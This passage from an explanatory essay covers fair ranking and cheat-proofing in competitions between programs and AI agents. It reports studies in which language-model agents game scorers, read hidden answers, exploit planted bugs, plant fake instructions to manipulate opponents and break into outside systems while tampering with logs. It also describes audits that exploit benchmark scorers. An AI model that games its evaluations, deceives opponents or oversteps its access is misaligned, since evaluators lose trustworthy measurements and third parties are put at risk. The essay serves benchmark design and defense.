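where the middle term is a draw against itself. The same calculation gives 1/2 for the others. Balduzzi and colleagues use the logarithm of the odds instead of points, but the entrants tie either way.

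| Entrant | Plain average | Plain average with a copy of C | Nash average with a copy of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| B | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| C | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The method can be unstable. Suppose A beats B 82% of the time, B beats C 82% of the time, and A and C are almost even. If C is slightly ahead of A, the three form a cycle and all tie for first. If A is slightly ahead of C, A beats both others and gets all the weight, and B drops to last place at 18%. A few games between A and C could decide which ranking results.

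The ratings can also be hard to interpret. Every entrant with a positive weight ties for first. When Balduzzi and colleagues applied the method to 20 players on 54 Atari games, a human tied with the best programs. If one entrant beats all the others, the ratings depend only on how each did against that entrant. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* objects that the method may judge agents on only a few tasks, however much data there is. The method also gives designers no way to weight important tasks more heavily. Although copies no longer matter, the weights still depend on which different programs entered. The method also needs results for every pair.

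### Ratings for language models

Any user of a site like Chatbot Arena can add prompts, and duplicate prompts can also distort the ranking. In *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) therefore treat the comparison as a three-player game. One player picks a prompt, and the other two, the "king" and the "rebel", each pick a model to answer it. The king and the rebel each earn more when their own model's answer is better, and the prompt player earns more when one answer is clearly better than the other. The rebel gets its worst possible payoff if it picks the same model as the king. A model's rating is how much the king's payoff would change if the king switched from equilibrium play to always picking that model.

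Liu and colleagues tried this on 17 models and 500 prompts. They then added copies of prompts on which the top-ranked model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had done badly. Gemini fell well down the Elo ranking with 250 added prompts, but it stayed first in the equilibrium ranking even with 500. Because Gemini 1.5 Pro also judged the answers, its first place is weak evidence that it was the best model, but the copies did lower its Elo ranking.

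In another simulation, developers kept releasing whichever model would get the highest rating. Under Elo, the models improved mainly at the skill the prompts tested most, while under equilibrium ratings they improved at a range of skills.

This method needs eight judgments of every pair of models on every prompt, which comes to 544,000 for only 17 models. The game also had at least 128 equilibria, so Liu and colleagues needed a rule for choosing one. A second kind of equilibrium left the top three models tied, while the first kind separated them. The method fully protects the rankings only against exact copies, though near-copies changed them only gradually. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also keeps copies from affecting the ratings in games with many players, without having to choose an equilibrium.

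Publishing the full table of pairwise results next to the Elo ratings is probably enough for a benchmark with a dozen entrants. Readers can then spot cycles, which the ratings alone don't show.

### The colluding teams of 2004

Extra entries distort a ranking much more when their authors write them to help one particular program. This happened in 2004, when researchers marked the 20th anniversary of Axelrod's work on the repeated prisoner's dilemma with a new tournament. There were 223 entries, and 112 of them came from one group at the University of Southampton. Rogers, Dash and colleagues (2007), in *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament*, describe how their programs worked. (A press report quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Is tit-for-tat the best strategy in games?* (2004) says there were 60 programs, but the group's own account gives four teams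 of 28.)

The programs could communicate only through their moves, so each began every match with a fixed series of moves that served as a password. Each team had one leader and 27 helpers, and the leader's password differed from the helpers'. A helper that saw the leader's password cooperated for the rest of the match, while the leader defected. In a 200-move match, the leader would collect 965 points over the 193 moves after the password, and the helper would collect none. Two ordinary programs that cooperated for those 193 moves would get 579 points each.

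The helpers cooperated with each other and defected on every move against everyone else, which kept down the scores of the leader's rivals. The leader played Tit for Tat against outsiders.

In one version of the tournament, noise sometimes flipped a program's move to the opposite of the one it had chosen. A single error could spoil a password, so the group used an error-correcting code, which spread a four-move password over seven moves so that a teammate could correct one error. If each move has a 10% chance of being flipped, both seven-move passwords can be recovered 72% of the time, compared with 43% for two plain four-move passwords.

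Slany and Kienreich report in *On some winning strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* that Southampton programs took the first three places in the standard league, which had no noise. The winner scored 117,057 points, 16% more than the best program from outside Southampton.

When a leader wins with the aid of helper programs, the win is weak evidence that its own strategy is good. In Rogers and colleagues' tests with 18 standard programs and 10% noise, Tit for Tat came sixth. When they added a team made up of four helpers and a leader that played Tit for Tat against outsiders, a member of the team won 96% of the tournaments.

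The teams followed the rules. The organizers had explicitly invited researchers to enter more than one program, and the call for entries allowed programs to cooperate. In *Prisoner's Dilemma Competition won by ECS team*, the University of Southampton announced the win as a victory for agents that collude.

But the organizers hadn't decided how far the permission went. Slany and Kienreich submitted an "emperor" with more than 10,000 helpers, and the organizers admitted only one helper. The pair estimated that just 100 more would have put them first. They also entered a disguised team under the name of an invented Romanian student, with deliberate spelling mistakes in the email, and the organizers apparently didn't notice. A disguised team is harder to justify than a declared one, because organizers can't limit how many programs each person enters if they don't know who the entrants are.

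### What organizers can do about collusion

For the 2005 tournament, the organizers capped entries at 20 per institution and added a league with only one entry per team. The cap made the main league fairer between teams, but it still wasn't a contest of individual strategies. More researchers entered teams, and three of the top four programs in the league without noise belonged to different teams.

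Because helpers sacrifice points, another idea is to remove the lowest scorers and replay the tournament. This works moderately well without noise, but with noise, Rogers and colleagues found that helpers scored well because they kept cooperating with each other while other programs retaliated against accidental defections. When the researchers repeatedly removed the program with the lowest total so far, their five-program team won every time.

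Organizers can also look for collusion in the programs or their matches. Slany and Kienreich proved that no procedure can decide, for every possible pair of programs, whether they collude in a certain simplified sense. This is less of an obstacle for organizers, who only have to examine matches of limited length between particular programs. The practical difficulty is telling collusion from coincidence. In the 2005 single-entry league, two of the weakest programs kept cooperating with the winner while it defected against them. Slany and Kienreich first suspected a hidden team, but concluded that the cooperation was most likely an accident because the two programs treated Slany and Kienreich's own entry the same way.

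*Automating Collusion Detection in Sequential Games* (Mazrooei, Archibald and Bowling, 2013) measures how much players' actions benefit one another, without assuming what collusion looks like, and tests this method on poker. A large unexplained benefit is a good reason to investigate, though it doesn't prove intent.

A simpler precaution is to recalculate the ranking without each author's extra programs. These have to be removed as opponents for all entrants, not just for the leader they help, because they also lower the scores of everyone else they play. Organizers can also prevent this kind of collusion by scoring every program against a fixed set of opponents they choose themselves, since entrants can't add helpers to the set.

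The crudest way to inflate a leading program's rating is to enter a helper program that loses to everyone. Nash averaging prevents this in two-player zero-sum games because it gives such a helper no weight. However, a helper that plays well against the leader's rivals but loses to the leader on purpose can still get a positive weight and raise the leader's rating.

### Kingmaking

In a match with three or more players, a player with no chance of winning can still decide who wins, which is called kingmaking. Suppose two equally good snakes share a board with a third that always chases whichever snake starts on its left. The snake on its right will win more often, even if the third snake's author didn't intend to help it.

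Something similar can happen in a league of two-player matches ranked by total points. In 2004, fourth place went to GRIM, a program that cooperates until its opponent defects once and then defects forever. It scored 100,611 points, seven more than Slany and Kienreich's more forgiving entry. Slany and Kienreich attribute GRIM's high place largely to the Southampton helpers, which made up about half the field and defected against every outsider. GRIM wasted almost no moves trying to restore cooperation with them. GRIM had also played 0.92% more games on average than the forgiving entry, which was enough by itself to explain the seven-point gap.

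Designers can reduce the effect by changing the seats and the mix of players from match to match, so that no entrant always benefits from the same neighbor. They can't eliminate it, because how a player treats weaker players is part of the game.

In Werewolf, an eight-player game in which two secret werewolves try to outlast the villagers, a model's win rate depends on its role and teammates as well as its skill. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues therefore used a game-theoretic rating, calculated from about 31,000 games, that estimates each model's contribution separately for each role.

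### Counting wins or adding up margins

A league can rank programs by how many opponents they beat or by their total winnings. The choice matters most when some entrants are very weak, because total winnings favor the program that wins the most from them. For example, Grok 4 came third in winnings in Game Arena's poker tournament, although it beat only three of its nine opponents.

In 2006, the computer poker competition held a tournament of each kind, and Hyperborean won both. *The 2006 AAAI Computer Poker Competition* (Littman and Zinkevich) reports the winnings for every pair in the tournament that ranked by total winnings. Hyperborean beat the other three entrants, which beat one another in a cycle. BluffBot won 0.53 small bets a hand from Monash BPP, Monash BPP won 1.17 from Teddy, and Teddy won 0.19 from BluffBot.

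BluffBot, Monash and Teddy had one win each, so ranking by wins would have tied them for second. Ranking by total winnings put BluffBot second, Monash third and Teddy last. Monash's place depended on its huge win over Teddy, which lost more to Monash than it would have by folding every hand.

By 2012, the poker competition was using two rules to rank programs from the same games. "Total bankroll" added up each program's winnings. "Instant run-off" repeatedly eliminated the biggest loser, so the best programs competed for first place without the weak ones. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Champions Declared in AI Poker Tournament*, written by a member of Hyperborean's team, Hyperborean won the run-off in two-player no-limit hold'em without losing a match to any opponent. But it came second on total bankroll to Little.Rock, which took a lot of chips from some of the weaker entries.

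Both results are valid. Taking chips from bad players is a real poker skill, and Hyperborean's designers hadn't built it to do that. Ranking by total winnings makes sense if the benchmark is meant to measure this skill, but it also rewards anyone who sneaks in a weak program that only their main entry can beat. A run-off is better for finding a program that plays well against strong opponents. Benchmark designers can also cap the margin in each match, so that a big win counts for more than a narrow one but can't decide the league by itself.

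### Separating skill from luck

Most games involve some luck, so a single match proves little. If two programs are evenly matched and a game can't end in a draw, the 95% confidence interval for a program's win rate after n games is roughly

50% ± 98%/√n.

That is about 10 percentage points either way after 100 games and 3 after 1,000. Halving the uncertainty takes four times as many games.

In Game Arena's chess matches, each model plays White in 20 of its 40 games against an opponent, which cancels the advantage of moving first. Poker competitions, including Game Arena's, replay the same cards with the players' positions reversed to reduce the effect of luck. The 2006 poker competition played 40,000 hands this way for each pair of players and estimated the remaining luck from the differences between batches. Hyperborean beat BluffBot by 0.05 small bets a hand, a small lead but three times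 its standard deviation, so it was very unlikely to be chance.

The games also have to be independent of each other. Waugh (2016), in *ACPC 2016*, had to withdraw the run-off results of that year's poker competition because the extra matches meant to separate the top four programs had all used the same sequence of cards. A random-number seed in the wrong format caused the repetition, leaving an effective sample of two.

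An accurate ranking sometimes has to include a tie. According to the organizer's announcement, *2017 No-limit Hold'em results available*, there was only a little over 65% confidence in the order of the top two programs on total bankroll, and playing enough hands to settle it would have cost too much. The Computer Poker Research Group's results pages mark top programs whose results do not differ significantly, which is more useful than declaring a winner.

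A confidence interval accounts only for luck in the games, not for the choice of entrants. In the example with two copies of C, B would still lead after a million games, with almost no statistical uncertainty. Designers can check how much a ranking depends on the choice of entrants by recalculating it without each entrant in turn, and then without each author's entire group of entrants. Removing either copy of C would restore the three-way tie.

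## Agents that attack the scorer instead of the opponent

More games and a wider range of opponents make a ranking more reliable only if programs earn their points by beating those opponents. A program that finds a flaw in the match engine can get points without playing well. One program did this in 1999, in the run-up to the first RoShamBo (rock-paper-scissors) programming competition.

### The program that predicted random numbers

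The contest was about predicting an opponent's next move, and entrants could practice with a sample tournament program. On September 14, 1999, Billings, the organizer, told them that manipulating the tournament program, cracking its random number generator or changing the data that other entries relied on was "not in the spirit of the competition". In a follow-up the same day, Billings announced that Nostradamus, a program by Tim Dierks, had won an unofficial "supermodified" class. Nostradamus worked out how the generator behaved and won every turn against the organizer's random player.

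A computer's random numbers usually come from a formula that gives the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number. Billings wanted the tournament's results to be reproducible, so entrants who brought their own generators also had to start them from a fixed number, on the mistaken assumption that nobody would work out the sequence.

Random play is safe only if the choices are unpredictable. The random player lost a point to Nostradamus every turn, or 1,000 over a full match, so it was as easy to exploit as a program that always plays rock. A program that fell back on the same generator when losing would have had no protection either.

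Billings congratulated Dierks, joked that a "cheat early and often" attitude would be welcome in the computer games industry, and kept Nostradamus out of the official event. He could instead have replaced the generator without affecting any legitimate entry. Nostradamus may not have been the only such program, because a reader commenting under Slashdot's *Rock-Paper-Scissors* in June 2000 recalled a section of cheating bots on the competition's website.

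The cheating was obvious because no program wins 1,000 turns in a row against a truly random player by luck. A program that cheated just enough to win by 30 points would have been much harder to catch, because chance typically moves scores against a random player by about 26 points either way over 1,000 turns.

### Flaws planted in text games

Palisade Research published an early study of language models cheating at chess, *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues, 2025). The agents had access to the game's full code, and another language model read records of their actions and judged whether they had cheated. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* that such studies are limited because they cover a single kind of task and because a language model can be an unreliable judge.

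Roth and colleagues planted flaws in advance instead, so that ordinary software could record every time an agent used one. They started with TextArena, a collection of text-based games, and gave the agents a simulated set of files to explore alongside each game. They planted four kinds of flaw:

- a hidden file with the answer to a puzzle (13 games)
- a bug in the game's code, which the agent could read (5 of the same games)
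- a file with both players' private instructions (8 two-player games)
- a file whose contents the game passed on to the opponent every turn (the same 8 two-player games)

In one two-player game, the players have secret roles and negotiate how to split $2. In one recorded game, Gemini 3.1 Pro opened the file of private instructions and learned that its opponent needed only $0.50 for a bus fare and had invented a story about needing more. It then decided to offer exactly $0.50. In another, it found the file that fed text to its opponent and decided to plant a fake system instruction there to accept any offer, even one that left the opponent with nothing. GLM-5 planned a false message about which goods were valuable. The last two plans exploit the fact that an opponent trusts whatever the match engine passes to it.

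Each model played every game on the leaderboard 15 times, in five runs of three consecutive plays. The table gives the share of runs in which the model used the flaw at least once.

| Model | Read the hidden answer | Used the planted bug | Read the opponent's instructions | Sent text to the opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56% | 32% | 26% | 0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 10% | 28% | 60% | 6% |
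| GPT-5 Codex | 24% | 40% | 26% | 3% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 12% | 50% | 29% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 8% | 34% | 31% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2% | 40% | 31% | 3% |
| o3 | 29% | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 11% | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0% | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 28% | 3% | 3% |

It's hard to call any of these models honest or dishonest in general. Gemini 3.1 Pro used planted bugs far less than the others, but it accounts for more than two-thirds of the tampering with opponents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never tampered with its opponents' instructions, but it used the planted bug in over a third of its runs. The rates in the last two columns are consistent with about 35 runs per model, so 3% is probably a single run, and small differences between models are not meaningful.

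The table doesn't show a clear trend over time either. The evaluation group METR reported in 2025 that o3 cheated in 30% of its runs on a set of AI research tasks, and o3 looked up hidden answers about as often in these games. The newer GPT-5.4 never looked them up, but it used the planted bugs nearly as often as o3.

Cheating by reading the hidden answer reliably helped models win, but using some of the bugs and private files made little difference to the results.

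Roth and colleagues also report how often each model won the games in which it didn't cheat, and they single out GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for winning often while cheating little. That win rate can overstate the skill of a model that cheats a lot. Suppose a model would win five games out of ten without cheating, but it cheats in four of the five it would have lost. It wins five of the remaining six games, so its reported win rate is 83% instead of 50%.

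### Did the agents know they were cheating?

Some of the recorded cases may not be real attacks on the scorer. The instructions allowed the agent to use the files and didn't say which ones were off limits. In the two-player games, the agent was also told that summaries of earlier matches might be in the same group of folders as the planted files, so it could come across its opponent's instructions while doing what the prompt suggested. Opening that file counted as a case even if the agent didn't use what it read. With the planted bugs, a weak model might make an illegal move by mistake and the game would accept it.

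In one experiment, Roth and colleagues varied how well they hid the answer in Wordle, a word-guessing game. Qwen3.6 Plus and Kimi K2.5 opened the file containing the answer in every run when the prompt gave its location, and in none when they had to find it themselves. Opening a file after being told where it is probably isn't strong evidence of bad character.

Confusion about the rules explains some of the cheating, but not all of it. Before making illegal moves in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about stacking disks, o3 wrote that it could "cheat" by ignoring the rules temporarily. When the prompt explicitly forbade hacks and unintended behavior, all five models in that experiment cheated less, but some cheating continued.

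In one Wordle game, Gemini 3.1 Pro found a bug that revealed letters but did not use it, on the grounds that doing so would break the rules. It then searched for where the game stored the secret word. Most people who run benchmarks would count both as breaking the rules, but the model apparently treated them differently.

Models also cheated more as the puzzles got harder. Roth and colleagues cut the number of guesses in Wordle from six to two and raised the number of disks in the Tower of Hanoi from three to seven, and in most cases the rate of cheating rose with each step. This is worrying for contests between programs, since an agent facing a much stronger opponent has little to gain from playing honestly. But telling agents that their opponent was very weak or very capable barely changed how often they cheated. The actual opponent stayed the same, so a real losing streak might still have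 an effect. Threatening to replace the agents if they lost also made little difference, though Claude and Gemini cheated slightly less.

A model that had cheated once in a series of ten Wordle games almost always cheated again. The models retained information from earlier games in the series, so once a model had found the answer file, it could use that location to find the next one. This is a simpler explanation for the repeated cheating than Roth and colleagues' claim that cheating is "addictive".

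In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In a report for METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded that the agents did this mainly to learn how the test's scorer worked. According to Greenblatt's summary under the same title (2026), the agents had a cheat for the whole test within four hours, then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept cheats, partly by attempting to tamper with logs.

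### Is everything the engine allows part of the game?

Breaking into another company's computers is clearly cheating, but many exploits are hard to judge, and people who enter programming contests have argued about them for decades.

One view is that anything the match engine permits is legitimate. After an amateur prisoner's dilemma tournament in which programs could read each other's code, one commenter argued that whatever the letter of the rules allowed was fair, since the point was to win. This view has much in its favor, because everyone can see where the limits are and people with scruples don't lose to people without them.

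An appeal to the spirit of a contest is much vaguer. In the discussion thread Billings started, one entrant asked whether it was within the spirit to exploit weak programs and fall back on a safe strategy when that failed. This is ordinary good play, and Iocaine Powder won with something very similar. Another entrant, Jason Hutchens, had been avoiding information the rules allowed, such as the number of turns in a match, because he thought programs could use only the record of past moves. Unclear limits can therefore handicap careful entrants without stopping anyone determined to cheat.

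The other view is that the designer's purpose determines what is allowed. *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* includes a proposal for a future tournament with the rule "This is about Prisoner's Dilemma, not the language you're working in", and violating the spirit of that rule would mean disqualification. The organizer of another amateur contest said that a bot would be rejected, for example, for reading the match engine's memory to see what the opponent had really played.

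Judging whether an entrant broke the rules or instructions separately from whether the score measures what the designer wanted resolves much of the disagreement. Dierks did nothing terrible, but a 1,000-point win by Nostradamus doesn't measure how well it predicts opponents, so the benchmark's designer has to discard that result even if no rule forbade it.

### Making a rival run out of time

Suppose programs in a prisoner's dilemma tournament can run each other's code before they move, with a limit of ten seconds. One commenter on the amateur tournament described a program that waits until just before the limit and then defects. Any opponent that simulates this program runs out of time, unless it has a timer that cuts the simulation short.

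This looks like a legitimate way to exploit an opponent. The stalling program uses only its own allotted time, and the commenter thought that anyone who ran another program without a timer was taking an obvious risk. Stalling also requires some understanding of how rival programs work. But it provides no evidence about when to cooperate, which the tournament was meant to investigate.

The proposals in *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* include banning timing tricks, on the grounds that they make programs too hard to analyze, and changing the payoffs so that stalling never helps. For example, both players could get −1 if one prevents the other from finishing. Two defectors get 1 point each under Axelrod's payoffs, so a program would then do better to defect openly than to stall. Changing the payoffs means nobody has to guess why a program was slow. However, a helper program whose own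 score doesn't matter could still stall to lower the scores of its leader's rivals.

A program that slows down the whole machine so that a sound rival misses its deadline is exploiting the scorer. The designers assumed that each program would get its full share of computing time, and the attack breaks that condition of the match. The match log may show the same timeout it would show if the rival had been slow through its own fault.

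Neither trick is evidence that an agent disobeyed unless its instructions covered that trick. Designers can report wins by timeout separately, as with programs that crash.

### Predicting a weak random number generator

Nostradamus seems like a clear case of cheating, but its method would be legitimate if the weak random number generator belonged to the opponent instead of the tournament. Suppose an entrant uses its own badly designed generator, and a rival works out the sequence from the moves it produces. The rival has found a pattern in its opponent's play, which is what Billings asked for, though the mathematics could be identical to that of Nostradamus.

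The difference matters even more in poker, because the match engine's random number generator also shuffles the cards. A bot that predicts the shuffle can work out its opponent's hand, so it could play badly and still win by a large margin.

Predicting a random number generator takes technical ability, arguably more than writing a decent rock-paper-scissors bot. A security benchmark might reward that ability. But in a contest about modeling opponents, a high score earned this way would lead readers to credit the program with a skill it hasn't shown.

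The Nostradamus case is weaker evidence about willingness to follow instructions. Billings treated Nostradamus as the winner of an unofficial class, and nothing in the posts suggests that Dierks tried to pass it off as an ordinary entry. If an agent read the organizer's request not to crack the generator, cracked it anyway and entered the result in the official event, that would be good evidence of disobedience.

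### Using a bug that nobody documented

In the version of the Tower of Hanoi with a planted flaw, the game accepts moves that put a larger disk on a smaller one, even though its written rules forbid them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 noticed the mismatch in the code, called it a bug and decided to use it to finish in far fewer moves. Unlike an accidental illegal move, this is evidence about an agent's willingness to follow instructions, because the agent knows the rule and breaks it anyway.

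The exploit is also evidence of ability, since the agent had to read the code and understand its flaw, but this isn't the ability the puzzle tests. Solving a seven-disk Tower of Hanoi by ignoring the sizes of the disks doesn't show any skill at planning.

Bugs are harder to judge when the written rules don't cover them. Designers can reasonably treat a strange behavior in the engine as part of the game if it affects everyone equally and every entrant knows about it, but if only one agent has found it, the ranking partly measures which agent happened to look for bugs.

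An agent that finds a bug can report it and play on honestly instead of exploiting it or keeping quiet. Reporting shows the same skill at reading code as an exploit would, and it makes the agent's intentions clear.

### Separating inability from restraint

A model that rarely cheats may be following the rules or may be unable to find the flaw. GPT-5.4 mini and Gemma 4 31B never opened a hidden answer file in the leaderboard games, and the results can't show which explanation is right. In the experiment with instructions, Roth and colleagues compared prompts that gave only the game and the goal of winning, told the agent to follow the rules, or forbade hacking. They didn't test a prompt that explicitly allowed the agent to use any flaw.

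Adding that condition would help a great deal. Let a be the share of runs in which a model uses the flaw when it has permission, and b the share when the prompt forbids it. As long as a is above zero, a rough measure of restraint is

1 − b/a.

Suppose two models each use the flaw in 4% of runs when the prompt forbids it. When the prompt allows it, the first model uses it in 80% of runs and the second in 5%. The first model's restraint is therefore 95% and the second's is 20%, but a leaderboard that listed only rates of forbidden cheating would show them as equally honest.

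## Preventing and detecting score exploits

Some agents will use a flaw in the scorer even when the prompt forbids it, so a prohibition alone isn't enough. Before release, designers can set clear rules and look for flaws in their scorer. During a match, they can limit what each program can access, and afterwards they can check the results.

### Stating the rules

A missing or overly broad rule makes cheating hard to judge later. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government evaluator at the standards agency NIST, had both problems in its prompts for CVE-Bench, where agents attack a server through a specified known vulnerability. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, the old prompt banned looking up any information about the vulnerability, although CAISI thought it reasonable to download the target software's source code. The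 prompt also didn't say that agents had to use the specified vulnerability, and some overloaded the server instead. The new prompt lets agents download the source code and counts a generic overload attack as a failure.

The rules of a contest between bots should settle questions that earlier tournaments left open, such as whether a bot may stall or cooperate with teammates. CAISI recommends stating every rule that evaluators intend to enforce and no others, because banning legitimate strategies makes agents look less capable than they are. Clear rules also helped CAISI with enforcement, as its automated reviewers raised fewer false alarms after it rewrote its prompts.

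Rules are easy to write, but their effect varies between agents. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), seven agents worked on machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts. Adding a rule about validation to the prompt lowered the overall cheating rate from 60% to 54%. GPT-5.4's rate fell from 62% to 38%, while DeepSeek's rose from 51% to 59%, though that increase is small enough to be due to chance.

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested two reminders: "Don't cheat!" and a request for the agent's own work. The reminders could reduce cheating substantially but didn't reliably prevent it, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more when asked for its own work. In one category of tasks, similar to the contests discussed here, an agent plays chess or Go against another model, and a configuration file reveals the address of a strong game engine that the agent isn't supposed to use. Without a reminder,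 Claude Opus 5.5 never tried to use the engine, GPT-6 Astra tried to in 25% of its games, and Grok 4.7 tried to in all of its games.

Changing the stated purpose of a task can also reduce cheating. An earlier chess study asked agents to beat the best chess algorithms. When Phan and colleagues instead asked agents to demonstrate their ability against "other players", cheating fell sharply. The original wording was arguably an invitation to use any means available, so part of the fall may come from clearing up a misunderstanding.

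Prohibitions can also make cheating harder to see. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes four small models that learned to cheat while training on coding tasks. Prompts that forbade cheating delayed and reduced it but didn't stop it, and the models' written reasoning often hid or disguised what they were doing. Designers should still forbid cheating, since an explicit rule makes a deliberate violation much easier to establish, but they also need defenses that work when agents ignore the rule.

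### Attacking the scorer before release

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, present BenchJack, a tool that looks for flaws in a benchmark before any model takes it. BenchJack gives a coding agent the benchmark's code and takes it through three stages:

1. The agent sets up the benchmark and maps every point where the scorer reads something that a tested model could have changed.
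2. It searches for eight kinds of flaw, with help from ordinary software that looks for risky commands.
3. It writes an exploit and improves it to get the highest score it can without solving any tasks.

The exploit has to start the benchmark in the official way and use only information and actions available to a model during a real test. Otherwise, the audit would only show that someone who controls a benchmark can fake a score.

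The audit covered ten benchmarks with about 8,600 tasks, including software engineering, web browsing, and desktop and terminal use. BenchJack's exploits got near-perfect scores on nine of the benchmarks and worked on fewer than 90% of tasks on the tenth, AgentBench. BenchJack reported 219 flaws in total. The next table lists the eight kinds of flaw, the number of benchmarks where each was a major flaw, and how each might appear in a contest between bots.

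| Kind of flaw | Benchmarks | Example in a contest between bots |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and scorer share an environment | 4 | A bot can edit the match engine's files |
| Answers come with the test | 2 | Agents can open the folder of held-out opponents |
| The scorer runs code or data from the agent | 2 | The engine treats a bot's reply as a program |
| Text can influence a model judge | 0 | A bot's log tells the judge that it played fairly |
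| Loose text matching | 1 | The scorer looks for a winning phrase anywhere in the log |
| Gaps in the scoring logic | 1 | A crash counts as a win for whoever moves first |
| The scorer trusts output that the agent can change | 4 | Each bot reports its own score |
| Unnecessary permissions | 0 | A bot can go online |

Even a small gap in a scorer's protections can allow an exploit. SWE-bench Verified's scorer restores the official test files before running them, so an agent gains nothing by editing them. But the scorer leaves other files that the agent has added, some of which can affect what the tests report, and it bases the score on that report. As *Truthgate* (2026) notes, a cheating agent controls the repository it leaves behind, which is what benchmarks of this kind score.

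*How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports similar results from a related audit. The team's agent solved no tasks but scored 100% on six of eight benchmarks, about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld.

These figures measure what a determined attacker with access to the benchmark's code can do. An agent that sees only its assignment will find fewer flaws. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) gave leading models only the task descriptions from five terminal-use benchmarks. The models could still cheat on 323 of 1,968 tasks (16%), which is a lot for a leaderboard where a few points separate the top entries.

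### How far repairs help

In the BenchJack study, a second coding agent repaired the benchmarks, and nearly all the original exploits stopped working. But when BenchJack audited the repaired benchmarks, it often found new exploits. The share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks, and SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable.

Wang and colleagues explain that some flaws are part of a benchmark's design. If the agent and scorer share an environment, for example, blocking one file leaves many others accessible. The four benchmarks that improved kept the agent and scorer more separate and had simpler, more predictable scoring. After up to three rounds of repairs, the share of exploitable tasks on these four fell from near 100% to under 10%, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld.

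A result of zero means only that BenchJack stopped finding exploits. Claude Code both attacked and repaired the benchmarks, so it may have missed the same flaws in both roles. A better final test would use a different attacker, ideally one that includes human experts.

Repairs to a scorer can also make it reject honest work. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark where agents repair faulty software systems, ran two programs on each task. One carried out the known solution and had to pass, while the other did nothing and had to fail. An arena can run the same check with a working bot and one that does nothing after every change to the match engine.

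This check also catches impossible tasks, which can provoke attacks. In an early version of Incident-Arena, the designers had left out required submission criteria, and Claude Opus 5 ran its own code on the grading machine, which trusted data that the agent had sent. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a similar case. A configuration error made a task unsolvable, and the model used an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems. The attempt set off a security alert but did no damage.

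Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) ran another kind of pre-release test for *OWE-Bench*. They told agents to get the highest score they could without doing the intended work, and some of these agents could read the scorer's code. Such tests are practical for OWE-Bench because it has only 26 long engineering tasks. For a benchmark with thousands of tasks, designers could attack the shared scoring code thoroughly and test a sample of the individual tasks.

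### What two bots can touch

Suppose two bots, A and B, each steer a snake around a board. In the simplest arena, the match engine loads both bots into its own process and writes the winner's name to a file that the leaderboard reads.

Bot A's code can then do almost anything the engine can. It could move B's snake, change the clock, read the random seed or name itself the winner in the result file. This can happen even if the engine has no bugs, because its designer trusted two programs written by people or agents who want to win.

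An arena is safer when each bot runs in its own container and the engine runs separately, where neither bot can access it. Running the bots as separate processes on one machine uses fewer resources, but they may still be able to read each other's files unless the designer also gives them separate accounts and permissions.

On each turn, the engine sends both bots a description of the board. Each bot has half a second to reply with "up", "down", "left" or "right", and the engine treats any other reply as a forfeit. It reads replies as plain text, never as code, and doesn't pass them on to the other bot. The engine then updates the board and records the moves itself.

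| What bot A might reach | Defense | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The board and rules | Run the engine separately | The rules have a bug |
| B's code and memory | Give each bot its own container | B's play reveals its strategy |
| The engine's input | Accept only four words | Bots signal through their moves |
| The result | Only the engine can write it | A missing result counts as a win |
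| The random seed | Choose it after the bots are final and keep it secret | The numbers are predictable anyway |
| The processor and memory | Give each bot a fixed share | A bot wastes its own time |

Programs can signal to each other through any channel, however narrow. The Southampton teams of 2004 recognized each other using only the moves "cooperate" and "defect". Designers therefore have to address collusion through rules on who can enter and how many programs they can submit.

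The seed has to be long as well as secret. A 32-bit seed has about 4.3 billion possible values, and a program that tries a million a second will get through them all in 72 minutes. At that rate, searching every 128-bit seed would take far longer than the age of the universe. The generator must also be cryptographic, so that nobody can work out future numbers from past ones. Designers who want reproducible results can publish the seeds after the tournament.

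Held-out opponents need similar protection. Agents shouldn't get logs of matches against these opponents, because language models can partly rebuild a program from its games. The arena should also delete each bot's container after the match, so that the bot can't save information for later matches.

*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), for example, ran the agents' code in disposable containers limited to one processor and 256 MB of memory, with no network access. Giving each bot its own processor also stops a bot from slowing its opponent down until the opponent misses its deadline.

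A round of 1,000 games with 200 turns each involves 400,000 replies from the two bots. If passing each reply between containers takes a millisecond, the round lasts almost seven minutes longer. This is a much smaller slowdown than the one that deterred Darwin's inventors from enforcing their rules.

CodeClash keeps the models out of the container where their programs compete, but this doesn't protect the programs from each other.

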